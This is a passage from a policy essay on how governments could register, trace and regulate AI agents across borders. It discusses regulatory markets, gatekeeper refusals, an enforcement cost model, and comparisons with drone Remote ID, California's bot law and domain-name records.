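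### Hadfield's private regulators

Hadfield, the legal scholar whose work on legal infrastructure includes agent registration, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed "regulatory markets" as another way to handle rules across borders. A government would set the result it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods.

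For instance, Brazil might accept one unauthorised payment in 10,000, and Japan only one in 100,000. A private regulator licensed by both countries could supervise an American provider's agents in both, applying each country's limit. The provider would deal with one regulator, and each government would keep the power to change its limit or withdraw the regulator's licence.

Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis, issuers of risky securities paid agencies to rate those securities, and the agencies rated many of them far too highly. Hadfield's design relies on governments to check regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that fail, so governments would still need their own experts and reliable data on what agents do.

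### How much should countries agree on?

Common rules would save companies a lot of work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that most agent providers serve several jurisdictions. An agent that gives basic legal help faces different restrictions in each of 51 American jurisdictions. Identity rules also differ between countries. According to *AI Identity*, China requires machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, Singapore's cybersecurity agency focuses on impersonation and wants organisations to keep a register of trusted agents, and the United States had no federal law on AI identity in April 2026.

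*AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests that providers first list everything their agent does outside their own systems, such as sending emails or making payments, and then check which rules each action triggers. A provider could reuse the same list in every country, though the rules would still differ.

In *Shaping global governance of AI agents* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Signé and Yee Amezaga argue that agents strain existing ways of governing AI. According to a Chinese-language account in Internet Law Review (2026), their main proposal is to shift from examining a model's output to asking what a system did, why it was allowed to do it and who is responsible. They want companies to check agents at several points while the agents work, and they want people affected by agents to have more influence on the rules. The account also suggests that each grant of authority should state which countries'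 laws apply. That could help Nadia's three companies plan ahead, although a private agreement can't override a country's criminal law.

Letting national systems differ has advantages too. Nobody knows yet whether Estonia's code for individuals, the American plan to register providers or a Chinese register of agents would work best, and countries can learn from one another's mistakes. A flaw in a single worldwide design would affect every country. According to another Brookings article, if AI governance has several centres, a failure in one doesn't disable the rest.

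The strongest reason to keep some differences between countries' rules is the danger of abuse. If every government could look up who owned any agent, an authoritarian one could trace a critic abroad through the agent that books their travel. Automatic disclosure between countries therefore isn't safe while they disagree about what people should be free to do.

It makes sense for countries to agree on technical matters such as identifier formats, timestamps, ways to revoke a credential and emergency contact points. They can keep their own rules on who must register, what agents may do and when officials may learn an owner's name. Companies would still have several sets of rules to follow, but they could build one system to do so.

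### The Manchester Compact

The latest attempt at an international agreement comes from the UK, which will lead the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
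- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a British AI law. A fair objection is that this delays domestic rules until other countries agree, which they may never do.

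The published aims concern powerful AI in general and don't mention agent registers, shared logs or the enforcement of judgments. Quick incident reports would help most with agent networks, especially if they were shared across borders. In the toy distributor example, the American provider could have used such a report to warn other websites that its agent was overloading them.

The G20's members include the United States, China, Brazil, Japan and the EU, which gives the Compact a wider reach than an agreement among Western countries. But G20 commitments aren't legally binding. The LEI also began with G20 support, in 2011, and by 2014 it had a foundation to run it. It became nearly universal only in markets where governments made it compulsory, so the Compact would probably need similar national laws to change how companies run their agents.

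## Why rules for agents are hard to enforce

Even if every G20 country made agent registration compulsory, some people would ignore the rule. Officials can't inspect every computer that might be running an agent, and many agents can run on a home computer. It is more practical to require businesses to refuse unregistered agents. This gives owners who want customers a reason to register, but it puts much less pressure on criminals.

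### The argument for compulsory registration

Voluntary registers tend to miss the agents that victims most need to trace. A law could require every owner to join, but it would achieve its purpose only if four things were true:

1. Officials can tell one agent from another well enough to list it.
2. Somebody notices when an agent isn't on the list.
3. The authorities can penalise a person or company for leaving it off.
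4. The register does more good than it costs.

The hospital's purchasing agent meets all four conditions. The hospital can list it as one product, a glove supplier can ask for its registration number, and a regulator can fine the hospital. Being able to trace faulty orders quickly also justifies some paperwork. Rules for other agents are harder to enforce.

Suppose Tom, a ticket reseller, downloads an open-weight model and runs an agent on his home computer. He could register the agent and give it a signing key, but there is no provider or cloud host to register it for him or report him. A ticket company sees only requests from a home internet connection. If it complains, the authorities may be able to trace Tom through his internet provider, as long as he lives in the same country. The model's developer is easier to find, but it doesn't know about Tom and can't delete the files from his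 computer. Tracing resellers one at a time would be expensive, and making everyone who runs an agent at home register would create a lot of paperwork for little public benefit, since most of them probably do nothing harmful.

If a fraudster registers an agent with a stolen identity, nobody notices anything wrong, and investigators start with an innocent person. Fraudsters can also rent identities, for example by paying a student €50 to register an agent. The authorities can punish the student, who may have no money and know nothing useful about the fraudster. Arbel and colleagues propose civil and criminal penalties for presenting fraudulent credentials, but the authorities would have to catch the fraudster before imposing them. A register could even make matters worse if businesses took less care with registered agents.

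When registration is cheap, an owner can list thousands of agents and discard each one as soon as somebody blocks it, so the register no longer helps anyone avoid that owner. Xiong and colleagues found that bulk registration is already common on Ethereum. A fee of €5 per agent would raise the price of 10,000 disposable entries to €50,000, but an honest company with 10,000 instances would have to pay the same. Registrars could instead verify each owner once and link all of that owner's entries so that they could remove them together, although an owner who obtained a second identity could evade this.

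Some agents work through a person's own browser, using that person's password, and the website can't easily detect them. Arbel and colleagues would not impose new identity checks on people who buy things themselves, so an agent that passes as its user avoids the check. Websites can look for inhuman speed or unusually regular mouse movements, but they will sometimes turn away people who use software to help with a disability. Registering these agents might not add much, because the account already identifies a person the authorities could penalise. It would mainly help to establish whether the person or the agent had placed an order.

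### Refusing unregistered agents

Tracking down the owners of unregistered agents one by one would take far more staff than regulators have, and the EU's AI Office already struggles to recruit specialists. Regulators would have less need to find these owners if their agents couldn't do much without registration. Most useful agents have to go through gatekeepers such as platforms and payment firms, so a law making gatekeepers ask for a registration number would give owners a reason to register. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the law might exclude unregistered agents from the legitimate financial system.

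*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule of this kind for AI models. Developers of the most capable models would have to register them before release, but wouldn't need a licence. They would describe each model's size, training data, security and test results, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The main penalty for not registering would be losing customers, because other companies would be fined for using unregistered models. Fines on developers would be a secondary penalty. Customers could look up a model in a public database or check its digital certificate, much as a browser checks a website's.

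The proposal borrows from existing rules that require banks to verify their customers and American pharmacies to check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for controlled drugs. These rules spread enforcement over many businesses, so the government needs fewer inspectors. McKernon and colleagues expect their rule to work best between businesses. Prosecuting everyone who used an unregistered chatbot would waste public money, but a phone maker that risked a fine would want the developer's guarantee before putting a model on its phones.

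The idea also works well for companies that choose an agent. A hospital could look up a purchasing agent before buying it and have the provider guarantee in the contract that it is registered. The glove supplier is in a weaker position, because it didn't choose the hospital's agent and has to decide whether to trust it when the order arrives. The supplier needs a check that takes a fraction of a second and works for agents from any country.

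Agents also far outnumber advanced models and change faster. A developer can review the entries for a few models twice a year, but an agent may get new tools every week. McKernon and colleagues wanted to cover only models more capable than those available in September 2024, which would have spared most small developers. A similar limit would not work for agents, since an agent with a modest model can do damage if it controls a bank account. A threshold based on what an agent has permission to do, such as spending more than €1,000 without approval, might work better.

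A register of models also doesn't show who uses them. If the developer of Tom's open-weight model had registered it, Tom would be following the rule to use only registered models, and the authorities still wouldn't know about his agent.

### What each gatekeeper can see and refuse

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The paying account, and what goes into and comes out of the model | Access to the model, for one account or one pattern of use | Agents that run on other companies' models or on downloaded ones |
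| Cloud host | The customer and how much computing it uses, but not necessarily what for | Computing power | Agents on home computers or with other hosts |
| Platform | The account and what it does on the site | A login, a message or an order | Agents that pass as their users |
| Payment firm | Payer, recipient, amount and time | A payment | Harm that involves no payment |

Model providers are best placed to see what agents are planning. A provider could notice a thousand instances preparing the same attack and cut off one account, which is far less disruptive than a shutdown order. But providers can miss activity they are able to see, as OpenAI did when it failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

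Proposals for cloud hosts mostly concern training powerful models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require large cloud companies to verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing, record their usage and turn away those who fail the check. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers whether similar checks could cover the everyday use of finished models, since the same companies provide the computers for both. Customers who train models are few, easy to identify and book computers for long periods, whereas everyday use consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. A harmful agent may need less computing than a shop's customer-service chatbot, so a threshold that spared ordinary customers would also miss most agents. *Beyond Training* also cites an argument that capable open-weight models make this kind of control partly obsolete,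 because people can run them without a large cloud company.

Payment firms have the most practice at checking customers. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) describes how they asked for government identification, addresses and phone numbers, and how firms such as Stripe examined customers' browsers and behaviour to keep automated users out. Their fraud filters flagged rapid purchases, although legitimate agents also buy quickly. Card companies have since begun to admit agents through programmes such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, and could add a registration check.

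*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that firms carry out "Know Your Agent" checks before they deal with an agent. A firm would find out which person or company stands behind the agent, what the agent can do, how much it may spend, and what evidence links its actions to somebody's instructions. The firm would keep checking afterwards, because the agent's model or tools might change.

When an agent controls an account by itself, it is less clear whom a payment firm should check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, concludes that a company hosting agents' cryptocurrency accounts would be responsible for customer checks on all of them. Regulators would then have a company to fine. However, *Private Again* (2026) points out that rules on identifying customers fit poorly with agents that pay with cryptocurrency or single-use card numbers. A bank can usually trace a single-use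 number to the customer who requested it, but the shop can't, and a cryptocurrency payment may not involve a bank. Payment checks also don't stop agents from breaking into computers, because they can do that without buying anything.

### The costs of relying on gatekeepers

A duty to refuse some agents gives large platforms an excuse to refuse their competitors' agents too. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) argues that platforms have strong commercial reasons to resist agents, which can come between a platform and its users. Giving agent providers more power wouldn't necessarily help users, because an agent also ranks shops and products, and its provider may profit from the ranking. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would limit the grounds on which a platform could refuse an agent and would let the provider appeal a refusal. Lawmakers could go further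 and let the registrar decide who qualifies, so that a platform would only check whether a registration was valid.

Small developers would suffer most from a fixed cost. A few hundred euros a year for forms and updates is negligible for Amazon but might stop a student from releasing a useful agent. If each gatekeeper also set its own tests, the student would have to pass all of them. A free basic registration that every gatekeeper had to accept would reduce this problem, though it would also make bulk registration cheaper.

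Gatekeepers would also learn more about people's lives. If every shop, bank and cloud host recorded the same registration number, they could combine their records to follow one person's agent almost everywhere. *Private Again* suggests that agent providers could keep records that only a judge could order them to release. An agent could also use a different number at each shop, which would make it harder for shops to combine their records but also to warn one another about a dangerous agent.

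### How many refusals would be enough?

A simple model shows why the number of gatekeepers that take part matters so much. Suppose an operator does business worth *B* a year through an agent. If the agent is unregistered, a share *q* of that business is closed to it, and the operator also has a chance *p* of receiving a fine *F*. Registration costs *c* a year. An operator who cares only about money will register if

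*qB* + *pF* > *c*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the business is worth €1,000 to the operator (*B*), the fine for not registering is €10,000 (*F*) and registering costs €200 (*c*). The authorities notice 5% of unregistered agents and fine the operators of a tenth of those, so the chance of a fine (*p*) is 0.5% and the expected fine (*pF*) is €50. If refusals close 10% of the business to unregistered agents, staying unregistered costs the operator €100 + €50 = €150, which is less than the cost of registering. If they close 30%, staying unregistered costs €350, so the operator registers. The two costs are equal at 15%.

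Without any refusals, the authorities would have to rely on fines. They would need to fine more than 2% of unregistered operators a year, over four times as many as before, or raise the fine above €40,000. Many small operators couldn't pay a fine that large, so the threat might not be credible.

The same rule affects small operators differently. If an operator's agent brings in only €300 a year, a 30% refusal rate raises the cost of staying unregistered to €90 + €50 = €140. This operator will either stay unregistered and lose part of the business or give up the agent. Cutting the cost of registration to €100 would lead the operator to register without any extra enforcement.

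The model's biggest omission is operators who intend harm. If they registered under their own names, they would lose their anonymity as well as pay the €200 fee. For a fraudster who values that anonymity at €5,000, registration effectively costs €5,200. Staying unregistered would cost only €1,050, even if every business refused unregistered agents. The fraudster would do better to target people who don't check, or to buy a stolen identity for €100 and pass every check. Refusals can make fraud more expensive, but they won't persuade many fraudsters to identify themselves.

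In the model, each refusal also counts as lost business. If three of ten glove suppliers refuse an unregistered agent, it can buy from the other seven and lose very little. A refusal by one of a few large payment firms is much harder to work around. Enforcement therefore works best where a few companies control access, which is also where the danger to competition is greatest.

Gatekeepers such as shops can lose business by refusing unregistered agents, and they lose the most when few agents are registered. If only 5% are registered, a shop that insists on registration turns away 95% of its potential customers' agents. A voluntary system could therefore stay small even if every shop would prefer a large one. A law requiring all large shops to start checking on the same day could solve this, provided that owners had enough time to register their agents first.

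### Drones

Owners of most American drones have to register them, but nobody checks the registration before a drone takes off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can count the registrations it holds, including 424,516 active commercial ones at the end of 2025, but not the drones missing from its register. Hobbyists need only one registration for all their drones, and the FAA's estimates of how many recreational drones are in use range from 410,000 to 1.93 million, so nobody can calculate a reliable compliance rate.

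Most registered drones must also broadcast an identifier and their location through a system called Remote ID, which the FAA compares to a number plate. Owners who don't comply have risked fines since 16 March 2024, according to FAA (2024). ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports that by April 2025, 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment. These figures don't measure the share of flights that use Remote ID, because some registered drones may no longer fly and others can legally fly without it at approved sites.

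An identifier is also of limited use if nobody receives it. Remote ID signals from drones reach about ten miles at most, and ASSURE found that the lack of a combined detection network made it harder to hold operators to account. Most flights last less than 35 minutes, which leaves little time to intervene. More than a fifth of the roughly 6,000 flights in one part of the study went above 400 feet, the usual legal limit, although some may have had permission. The signals alone couldn't show whether an operator was following the rules or why the drone was flying.

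GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the police forces they contacted knew little about Remote ID, the identifying signal that drones broadcast. The FAA was building a system to give police the owners' details but had no plan or timeline for releasing the system. Police who picked up a signal might therefore have had to wait to learn who owned the drone. An agent register would have a similar weakness if investigators couldn't search it quickly.

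Penalties have mostly followed dangerous flights. In February, FAA (2026) announced fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025, and action against the licences of eight pilots. The maximum allowed was $75,000 per violation. DroneXL (2026) notes that none of the fined operators had registered their drones or held a commercial drone licence. Some flew near the Super Bowl and others close to aircraft fighting a wildfire, where people were much more likely to notice an unregistered drone than over an empty field.

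Larger penalties are possible when a business breaks several rules. In August, FAA (2026) proposed a fine of $289,215 against Gorge Drones for allegedly spraying fertiliser 15 times without the necessary certificate. The FAA also alleged that the drone was unregistered and lacked an airworthiness certificate, so we can't tell from this amount how large the fine for failing to register alone would be.

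### California's bot law

California has restricted undisclosed bots since July 2019. Its law, SB 1001, forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive that person about the content of a message and to sell something or influence a vote. Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) pointed out that a prosecutor has to prove both intent and knowing deception. A shopping agent that never mentions being an AI might therefore not break the law.

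The law contains no penalties of its own and doesn't let deceived people sue under it. Perkins Coie says California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under a separate law on unfair competition. It adds that companies often can't tell whether the person they are dealing with is in California. An agent that contacts strangers across the internet would have the same difficulty.

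California's bot law exempts service providers of online platforms, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). A social network can detect thousands of accounts posting in the same pattern, but this law doesn't require it to label or remove them. The duty to disclose a bot falls on whoever uses it, who may be anonymous. The law counts an account as a bot only if a person is responsible for almost none of its activity, so an account that a person and an agent share could fall outside the definition.

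### Domain-name records

People who register an internet domain have to give their contact details, and many of the details have been wrong. In a study for ICANN of 1,419 records (ITPro, *ICANN*), 23% were fully accurate and 8% were patently false (PR Newswire, *Authoritative Study of Domain Name Data Accuracy Released*, 2010). About 75% eventually led back to the owner.

Later figures look better, but they measure only whether contact details work, which is an easier test. ICANN (2018) found that 98% of records had at least one working email address or phone number, although only 60% of phone numbers worked. Email, phone and postal details all worked in 55.5% of records. Working contact details may not belong to the owner, so these figures don't show how many owners an investigator could find. A registrar for agents could likewise report very high accuracy by checking only that somebody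 answered an email.

Registry Services, the company that runs the .US domain, checks its entries more actively. Its *usTLD WHOIS Accuracy Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 94.6% of 5,000 randomly chosen domains passed a check for obvious errors, such as a missing phone number. In a separate audit of 23,955 domains, the company asked owners to confirm their required connection to the United States where it was in doubt. It deleted 1,136 domains whose owners didn't satisfy the check, along with another 34,672 that used the same details, or about 30 more for each failed check. A registrar of agents could deal with bulk registrations in the same way if it recorded each agent's owner, though an owner who used different details every time would be harder to catch.

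Deleting a domain is also more effective than deleting most agents' register entries would be, because browsers need the domain system to find a website by name. The Agent Name Service would have some of this advantage because it builds each agent's name from a domain. But victims don't need to look up an agent's name if the agent contacts them first.
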